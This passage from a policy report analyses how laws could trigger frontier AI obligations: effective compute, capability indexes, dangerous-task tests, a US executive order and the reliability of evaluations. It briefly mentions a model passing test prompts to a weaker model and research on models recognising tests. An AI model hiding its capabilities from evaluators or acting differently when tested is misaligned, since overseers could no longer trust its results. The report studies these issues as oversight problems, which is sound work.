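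Suppose the test measures avoidable loss, the part of the loss that more training could remove. (Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly.) With the reference method, avoidable loss is 1.0 at 10^22 operations and falls by 20 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, so it reaches 0.51 at 10^25 and 0.41 at 10^26. A developer trains a new model with 2 × 10^25 operations and gets an avoidable loss of 0.391. The reference method would have reached only 0.479 with that much compute, and would have needed 1.6 × 10^26 operations to reach 0.391. That is eight times as many, so the new method has an efficiency multiplier of 8:

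effective compute = physical compute × efficiency multiplier

(2 × 10^25) × 8 = 1.6 × 10^26

The training run used a fifth of the operations in California's threshold, but the model's effective compute is well above it.

Now suppose an optical computer that performs no countable operations produces a model with the same avoidable loss. There is no physical compute to multiply, but the analyst can still read the model's effective compute off the reference curve without knowing what the optical computer did. The result is also 1.6 × 10^26. The law could keep its threshold of 10^26, and the developer would have a total to report.

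For the optical computer, however, effective compute is just the test result in different units. On this curve, "at least 10^26 operations of effective compute" means the same as "an avoidable loss of 0.41 or less". The trigger therefore has the same problems as a loss threshold, including leaked test texts and systems that weren't trained to predict text. It also gives less warning than on ordinary chips, because a developer using H100s can multiply the planned operations by its last model's multiplier, while the optical computer's owner has to extrapolate from smaller models trained on the same machine.

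### How Anthropic and OpenAI used it

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic wanted the tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous, so that a fourfold increase between tests would not make it dangerous. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough.

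The sixfold buffer was hard to measure. In a 2024 review that it still publishes with the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed the tests in one area around the buffer. It could not predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as one way for a model to count as "notably more capable" and so need a full assessment. Anthropic planned to measure the increase during pretraining, on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called this "an open research question". Anthropic could not convert better fine-tuning and prompting into effective compute, so it required a new assessment after six months' worth of those improvements.

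Later versions rely more on judgment. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and separately analyses any newly released model it considers "significantly more capable" than those already covered. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of dangerous capability, and according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, it doesn't depend on specific legal compute thresholds.

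A company can tolerate a rough measure of effective compute because it compares each model with one of its own recent models and has all the records. If it overestimates the increase, it runs some unnecessary tests. A law would need a single reference for all companies, and a developer just above the threshold would have a reason to challenge it.

### How fast do training methods improve?

If a legislature wanted a single multiplier for the whole industry, it would need to know how fast training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made an influential estimate from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from an equation that relates loss to a model's size and the amount of training data:

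loss = E + A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ data^β

E is the loss that always remains, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in parameters and data, and looked for the percentages that best fitted the results. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

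The central estimate comes to a gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace its sources in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes each made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains together gave 21.7 times, but when they tested all the changes at once, the gain was only 7.9 times.

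They extrapolated to bigger training runs and estimated a much larger total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. That total is closer to the estimate from Ho and colleagues but still 6.5 times lower. The extrapolation is long, from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs of about 10^22 operations. California's threshold is thousands of times higher than that.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite recent work that points in different directions. Whitfill argued in 2025 that the estimate from Ho and colleagues may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more compute. Also in 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Neither long-run figure includes that gain. Both figures also stop in 2023, so they omit the sharp acceleration in pretraining that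 METR found in 2026.

### Why the multiplier depends on scale

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary dense network in a training run of 10^20 operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Each figure is correct only for runs of about that size.

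This happens when the new method's loss falls faster than the old method's as compute increases. If avoidable loss falls in proportion to compute^−a with the reference method and compute^−b with the new one, then:

efficiency multiplier ∝ compute^(b/a − 1)

When a and b are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. To produce Davidson's numbers, b has to be only about 11 per cent larger than a, a difference that would be easy to miss in small experiments.

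Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But the improvements to transformers that they tested gave about the same gain at every scale. In their extrapolation, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both scale-dependent changes, accounted for 88 per cent of all progress on a logarithmic scale.

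The choice of reference affects how fast methods seem to improve. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models that all use the same method. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the gap widens as the models get bigger, but it stays at twice that of dense transformers. A reported 63 per cent improvement in algorithms might therefore mean only that developers had bought more chips.

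The effect is smaller when a company compares this year's method with last year's. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 method would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. If the company tests the 2026 method with 10^25 operations, the 2025 method needs 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress in roughly the first way, and that this is the source of rumours about tenfold yearly gains. The two measurements would differ much more under a law that kept the same reference for ten years.

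Scale dependence also matters for new hardware. A new kind of machine may make a new training method practical, and it will probably train small models first. If the method's advantage grows with scale, those small models will show little of it, and a regulator who relied on them would underestimate the machine's first large model.

### How two analysts could disagree

Suppose a developer uses the method in Davidson's first example to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of effective compute. One analyst measures the method's multiplier in small runs, gets 1.1, and calculates an effective compute of 5.5 × 10^25, which exempts the model. Another analyst measures the multiplier at 10^25 operations and gets 4, so the effective compute is 2 × 10^26 and the law covers the model.

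The second analyst's estimate is better but costs far more. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^20 operations costs about $139. A run of 10^25 costs about $14 million, and the reference method needs another $56 million of computing to match it. Most outsiders could afford only the small runs, so they would tend to conclude that the model is exempt.

Even if the analysts agree on every measurement, they may draw the reference curve differently. Gundlach and colleagues found that avoidable loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.093, close to the 20 per cent per tenfold increase in the first example. They note that an earlier study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, found an exponent of −0.154. The model discussed earlier, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, had an avoidable loss of 0.391, where the reference method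 would have reached 0.479. Its effective compute is about 1.8 × 10^26 with an exponent of −0.093, but about 7.5 × 10^25 with −0.154, which is below the threshold.

The analysts could also test the model at different stages. One might use its pretraining loss, which reasoning training doesn't change, while the other might use its capability after reasoning training. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If so, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would have an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 on the first measure and about 2 × 10^26 on the second.

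### Heim and Koessler's objections

Most of these disagreements are examples of an objection raised by Heim and Koessler, that nobody has agreed on which performance measure to use or when to apply it. Loss is easy to measure and changes smoothly with compute, but it can poorly predict what a model does in the world. Benchmarks are closer to real use, but scores can jump suddenly and depend on how the tester words the questions. Because effective compute combines compute and performance in one number, it might also be mistaken for a complete measure of risk.

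They also object that a developer can't know a model's effective compute before training it, and that forecasts are unreliable. How easily a developer could evade the threshold depends on the measure. In the first example, a developer who made the model's avoidable loss just 5 per cent worse would lower its effective compute from 1.6 × 10^26 to slightly below 10^26. A small change in loss always means a large change in effective compute, because the reference method needs much more compute for each further improvement.

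Effective compute is harder to verify than an ordinary FLOP count because an inspector needs the model's performance as well as details of its training. A company that published both its physical and its effective compute would also show competitors how efficient its methods were. Even the figure for physical compute is uncertain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no government has set up an independent technical way to check them.

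Evidence published since Heim and Koessler wrote hasn't resolved these objections. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves but not a training total for each model, so outsiders still can't calculate the multipliers. The research on scale dependence gives analysts another reason to disagree.

### An official multiplier

A government agency could reduce the arguments by publishing one multiplier each year. If the multiplier for 2028 were 3, every developer would multiply its operation count by 3 and compare the result with 10^26. The rule would be clear, since a developer could do this calculation before training. It would also be as easy to verify as an ordinary operation count, because the inspector wouldn't need to test the model.

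But a common multiplier of 3 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25, and both ignore differences in efficiency between developers. The multiplier also wouldn't help with a machine that performs no countable operations, because its total would still be zero.

The agency could publish a separate multiplier for each training method and size of run. That would be more accurate, but developers would dispute which category their runs belonged to, and the agency could list only the methods it knew about. Companies keep their best methods secret, so the newest ones would be missing from the list. A company training on a new kind of machine would probably be using one of these unlisted methods.

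The agency would also need a way to choose the multiplier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, recommends using capability tests to recalibrate a threshold. Each year, the agency might find out how much compute an efficient developer needs to reach a fixed score, and set the multiplier accordingly. This seems a good use for effective compute, because a 30 per cent error in the national multiplier matters much less than the same error in a ruling about one company's model.

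### A threshold that falls on a schedule

A legislature could instead write the expected progress into the law, so that the threshold falls every year without an agency decision. Developers would know the figure years ahead, but choosing the rate is difficult. The table starts from 10^26 and uses the middle and the two ends of the range from Ho and colleagues.

| Compute needed halves every | After one year | After two years | After three years |
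|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

After three years, the thresholds under the slowest and fastest schedules differ by a factor of about 25. At the rental price used earlier, a training run at the threshold would cost about $23 million under the slowest schedule and less than $1 million under the fastest. The fastest schedule would extend the law to many small laboratories.

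Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how quickly a threshold should fall, because society may also get better at defending itself. If people use AI to fix security flaws, for example, a model with the same abilities would do less harm. They also discuss a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run so far. Regulators wouldn't have to guess a rate, but the threshold would rise when companies trained bigger models, even if better methods had made smaller models dangerous. Heim and Koessler want regulators to be able to correct a threshold whichever way it moves.

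A schedule also needs a rule for which date determines a model's status. On the eight-month schedule, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt at first but above the threshold a year later, even if the model hadn't changed. The law could use the day training starts, which is clearest for the developer, or the day of release, which would discourage companies from starting a run early to stay exempt. Neither choice makes the operation count harder to verify. But a schedule can't account for a sudden jump in hardware, and like the common multiplier, it doesn't cover machines that have no operation count.

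### An official reference method

Only an official reference curve would cover that machine. A standards agency could publish a complete training recipe, including the code and data, and use it to train models of increasing size, then release the resulting curve. Anyone with enough chips could repeat the smaller runs. Developers could no longer choose a convenient reference. They also wouldn't have to reveal their own methods, because the regulator would need only the new model's test result.

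The agency probably couldn't afford to measure the whole curve. Training a deliberately outdated reference model with 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million, but training one with 10^26 would cost about $139 million. The agency would therefore have to extrapolate the top of the curve, where the legal threshold is. If the largest reference run used 10^24 operations and the estimated slope were 10 per cent too steep or too shallow, a model with a true effective compute of 1.6 × 10^26 could be estimated at anywhere from about 1.0 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^26.

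The law could remove that uncertainty by declaring the published curve correct for legal purposes, even if later experiments showed that the reference method would have done better or worse. Every model would then have a definite effective compute, whatever machine trained it. But each point on the official curve would correspond to one fixed test result, so the legislature could write that result into the law instead of a number of operations. In the first example, the law would impose frontier obligations on any model with an avoidable loss of 0.41 or less. That is clearer than asking a developer to convert the loss into operations that nobody performed, and inspectors would have one less calculation to check.

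## How would a rule triggered by capability work?

A law could base its trigger on what the finished model can do, such as answer hard science questions or break into a computer network, instead of on its prediction error. In principle this is the most hardware-neutral kind of trigger, because the examiner can set a task and mark the result without knowing what machine trained the model. A capability test can also cover some systems that have no usable loss. For example, a spiking machine that learned to attack networks without predicting text could still take a hacking test once somebody connected it to the target.

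Capability triggers come in three designs. The law can cover models that reach a minimum score on a general index of ability, models that can perform a named dangerous task, or models that someone judges to match the best ones available.

### A score on a general index

The best-known general index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines 59 benchmarks, or standard tests, and gives scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The tests range from school mathematics to operating a computer desktop.

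Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a plain average would favour those that took the easy ones. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

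expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Two of the tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

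Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that would make the observed results likely. Many combinations fit reasonably well, so each model gets a range of plausible scores. The published score is the average of that range, and the 90 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses only benchmark results, so a model trained on unfamiliar hardware would get its score the same way as any other.

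One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 between those in the same category. But these figures come from existing models, most of which were trained in similar ways on similar chips. A model trained on very different hardware might have more uneven abilities, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

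Suppose a law set its threshold at 160. In October, the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported scores of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, it reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The law would cover all six models but exempt Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model from September that scored 157.

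Models closer to the threshold are harder to sort. These are Epoch AI's figures for the strongest models released by early August, from before a small change of method in November:

| Model | ECI score | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
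| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4 to 161.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 155.6 to 159.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |

If the law uses the published score, it covers four of these models. If it requires 95 per cent confidence that a model is above 160, it covers none of them, because every interval starts below 160. If it includes every model whose interval reaches 160, it covers seven. A statute would have to specify a confidence level as well as a score.

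A model's score can also change when the model hasn't. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, and it may revise the two fixed points. The November change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, which is roughly how far GPT-5.6 Sol is from the threshold. A legislature could freeze the benchmarks and their difficulties when it passes the law, but developers would have years to train for those tests, and scores would rise faster than real ability.

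A fixed score threshold, like a fixed loss threshold, would cover weaker developers over time. GPT-5 set a record in August 2025 with a score of 150. Eleven months later, the start-up Thinking Machines released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, which scored 148.7 and 150.2. A threshold of 150 would cover Inkling-Small and exempt Inkling, although their uncertainty intervals overlap too much to tell which is stronger.

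Developers could still use an index internally. Anthropic uses its own version in the evaluations for its safety policy, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes. Anthropic can consider the score alongside other evidence, whereas a statute would have to attach legal consequences to a one-point difference.

### A dangerous task

A general index doesn't show whether a model can do anything harmful, so companies mostly define their own triggers by specific abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares four kinds of threshold and finds that capability thresholds are the most common in company frameworks.

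| Kind of threshold | What triggers it | The Forum's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The computing used for training | Easy to measure, but can miss small dangerous models and include large harmless ones |
| Risk | The estimated probability and size of the harm from releasing the model | The most direct link to harm, but very hard to estimate |
| Capability | An ability that would be unacceptably dangerous without safeguards | Easier to measure than risk, but ignores how people will use the model |
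| Outcome | The model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to an intolerable result | A promising compromise between compute and risk |

Aviation regulators can use risk thresholds, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no such record. The Forum's example of a capability threshold is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

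Of the four, only the compute threshold depends directly on the training hardware. Hardware would affect a risk estimate indirectly, since cheaper chips let more people run a dangerous model, but in that case the risk has actually increased.

A framework can also attach different duties to different levels of ability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels: "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" for models that could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

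These thresholds describe abilities in words, which somebody has to turn into tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists several tasks that a company must do: choose the level of hacking ability that calls for closer assessment or stronger safeguards, decide from the evidence whether a model has reached it, and decide which safeguards are enough. A law that left the first two tasks to the developer would let the developer decide whether the law applied.

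A legislature could reduce that discretion by naming the task, but whether a model was covered could then depend on which task it named. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch AI's researchers asked GLM-5.3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, to attack web browsers in an offline test environment. The model used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. GLM-5.3 would therefore have frontier obligations if the legal test was breaking into Firefox, but not if it was breaking into Chrome.

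A cyber index would avoid relying on one browser, but it could still exempt a model capable of serious attacks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* builds such an index by adding 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, because the general index contains almost none. GLM-5.3 scores 160 on it, while Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI considers a major advance in building attacks, scores 165. A threshold of 165 would have exempted GLM-5.3, even though it could compromise a browser with 200 million users. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores rest on only a few tests.

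A task also needs a budget. If the law allows $1,000 of computing for each attempt and a new chip makes the model ten times cheaper to run, the model can do ten times as much work per attempt and might pass a test it used to fail. The result can therefore depend on the hardware that runs the model, even if it doesn't depend on the hardware that trained it. Limiting the number of attempts would remove some of that dependence, but a legislature might want the result to change when running the model gets cheaper, because cheaper attacks are more dangerous.

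The law must also state which version of the model to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June because it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A tester could measure Opus 4.8 while believing it was Fable 5, and the two models are on opposite sides of a threshold of 160. Testing a version without safeguards avoids this error. It also makes more sense for duties such as protecting the model against theft, because a thief could try to remove the safeguards.

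### A match with the best current models

The law can compare a model with the frontier, as the EU's "match or exceed" standard does, instead of fixing a score or a task. The statute then needs no number, and whoever judges the model can consider abilities that no benchmark covers yet.

Statistics can support such a judgement. Since November, Epoch AI has been able to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although both had scored 169, and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored about 3 points lower. The second figure is surprisingly high, given that the intervals in the August table are about 6 points wide. This is probably because much of the uncertainty is about how far the newest models are above the two fixed points,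 which affects all of them alike. An authority could therefore be more certain that a model is more capable than another named model than that it scores above 160.

A threshold set relative to the best model can also release existing models from their obligations when a better one appears. Suppose the law covers every model within 10 points of the best. On 8 November the best score was 169, so the threshold was 159. The next day, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the threshold to 164. Based on their August scores, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol would have lost their frontier obligations, although they were just as dangerous as the day before.

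The law would also have to define the frontier. If unreleased models count, no developer can know where the threshold is, because it can't test its competitors' unreleased models. Counting only released models seems more workable, because the first company to get far ahead can still tell that it is ahead.

### The secret benchmark for "covered frontier models"

The United States government has created a capability trigger, although it covers only cyber abilities and leads to a voluntary programme. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to decide how strong those capabilities must be for a model to be "designated a 'covered frontier model'". The order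 contains no operation count, cost or score, so a model trained on any kind of machine could qualify.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency. Read literally, the order gives the NSA director the power to set the threshold. It is less clear about who applies the threshold to each model, but presumably the NSA director does that too.

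Under a voluntary framework, developers can then ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model, and help it choose trusted partners for early access. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

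The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the order as prohibiting mandatory licensing. The order's wording is weaker, since it states only that the relevant section does not authorise a licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

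The administration soon found another way to restrict a model. On 12 June it forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market, as Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department imposed the measure through export controls, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

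Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). OpenAI added that this should not become the long-term default. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.6 to 9 July.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November 2026 The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it.

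Lawfare, Lee and the Center for American Progress all see these events together as a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, takes a similar view, and its author had predicted that the voluntary programme would amount to compulsory pre-approval. But the June restrictions are weak evidence about capability triggers, because officials imposed them weeks before finishing the framework. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and a government with export-control powers can intervene this way with or without a benchmark.

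The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the benchmark provides the structure a mandatory regime would need and is a sounder basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. It does seem better on hardware neutrality, since the Biden order relied on an operation count. A mandatory regime would need a wider test, though, because the benchmark would not cover a model that is bad at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

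Keeping the NSA's test secret stops developers from training for it, but also from working out alone whether their models qualify, as with a secret text for measuring loss. The right to ask in advance reduces that uncertainty only for developers willing to involve the government early. Secrecy also avoids giving criminals a list of hacking attacks worth automating, but it prevents courts and competitors from checking whether the NSA treats similar models alike. If the duties became compulsory, the NSA could publish its method and a practice set.

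### When the duties can start

A capability trigger cannot impose duties before a model is trained unless the law relies on a forecast of the model's capabilities. A developer that plans a training run of 10^26 operations knows from the start that it will cross California's threshold, but under a capability trigger it might not learn that the duties apply until the model is finished.

Lawmakers can accept the delay and attach duties to later steps, much as the executive order ties government access to a planned release. That works for publishing a safety report or getting an outside test. It doesn't protect a model from theft before release or prevent harm from a model the company is already using internally.

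If some duties have to apply during training, the law could impose them when a developer expects its model to cross the threshold, as it could with loss. The order has a voluntary version of this, since developers can ask about models still under development. A compulsory version would need an objective standard, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duties by not making a forecast. For example, the duties might begin when a reasonable developer would see at least a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. A percentage that low would cover some models that fall short of the threshold, but the duties could end after a final test showed this.

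Forecasts can be badly wrong even for ordinary hardware. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. At the trend of 14 points a year, the score for November would be about 168, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. A developer relying on the trend would have expected to stay below a threshold of 170 and would have exceeded it by 4 points. Developers have better evidence than a public trend, including tests of their own smaller models, but a company using a new kind of machine for the first time would have little of it.

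Testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, makes the forecast less important. Anthropic's first safety policy scheduled such tests by effective compute, and California's expert report recommends independent testing at every stage of training. A law could combine these tests with a lower warning threshold. If a model gains at most 5 points between tests, a warning threshold of 155 would trigger the security duties before the model reached 160.

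A half-trained model is hard to test because it can continue text but may not yet follow instructions. Testers would usually need to give it some extra training first, or its score would understate the finished model's ability. Scores might also rise by more than 5 points between tests once reinforcement learning began, so the warning threshold would need a larger margin at that stage. For hardware with no operation count, the law could schedule tests by date or by the share of planned training data used.

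A developer's previous model can also serve as the forecast. Once a company has produced one model above the threshold, the law could treat its next large training run as covered from the first day. SB 53 already imposes lasting duties on a company once it has trained one frontier model, and the same approach would work with a capability score. Established companies would then avoid most arguments about forecasts, and the law would use expected capability and checkpoint tests mainly for newcomers.

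Repeated testing is the only one of these methods that fits a machine that keeps learning after release, because there is no final model to forecast. Each result could be valid for a limited time, like a car's safety inspection, with an earlier test if the owner put the machine to a very different use. The inspector would also have to decide how many machines to test, because two that started with identical abilities might have learned very different things by the end of the year.

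## How reliably can capability be verified, and who pays for the testing?

A capability trigger makes a developer's legal obligations depend on a test score. A score that is too low can exempt a dangerous model, and one that is too high can impose frontier obligations unnecessarily. Testers can correct many of these errors, but this usually requires more tests, which someone has to pay for.

### How hard did the testers try?

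Test results can depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an older example. In its tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a few basic tools fixed about 33 per cent of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, but the best public setup with the same model fixed 62.2 per cent. If a law had covered models that could fix half the bugs, whether it applied to this model would have depended on which setup the tester used.

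In a later and much more careful study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. It let the models use far more tokens than testers usually allow and submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five, it was told only that the answer had been saved.

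| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

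The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. More important for a law, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. Testing with a small token budget would therefore understate the strongest models' capabilities most. On a separate set of hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

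Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models were told whether they were right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. Testing with feedback is probably the realistic condition for hacking, since an attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again.

A law can't simply order testers to set everything to the maximum. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs the same agent tests on many models, more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites research in which even minor settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changed the ranking of the top models.

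The legal test would therefore have to specify the budget, the tools, the number of attempts, the feedback and the required success rate. Hugging Face notes that on one customer-service benchmark, performance can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Requiring eight successes in a row is sensible for a product, but a criminal may need only one.

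### Leaked questions and easy tests

Models do better on questions they have seen in training. Keeping some questions secret is the best protection, but many benchmarks don't do it. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven kept no questions secret and five others kept the wrong kind secret. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard dropped one of its agent setups in December 2025 after finding leaked test data in it.

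If test questions get into the training data, the error mostly hurts the developer, as it does when a text used to measure loss leaks. The developer would therefore have a good reason to keep the questions out, but an outsider can't tell how many got in without searching the data.

Some tests are also badly made. In the original version of that customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks.

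A benchmark saturates when the best models get almost everything right. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model's expected score on ARC-AGI rises from 72 to 86 per cent when its capability rises from 150 to 154, but only from 99.4 to 99.8 per cent when its capability rises from 170 to 174. On a test of 400 questions, the second increase is a difference of one or two answers, which a few mistakes in the answer key could hide. A threshold near the frontier therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests.

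Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores rank models but don't measure the distance between them. The size of a point on Epoch AI's index depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes, and other curves fit the data about as well. This makes it harder to measure how fast AI is improving. The problem matters less for a fixed threshold, which depends only on the order of the models, but it would matter for a rule that covers every model within 10 points of the best.

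### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. Twelve models classified 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. The wording of the question affected the results, so the researchers selected up to five questions for each model that best brought out its ability.

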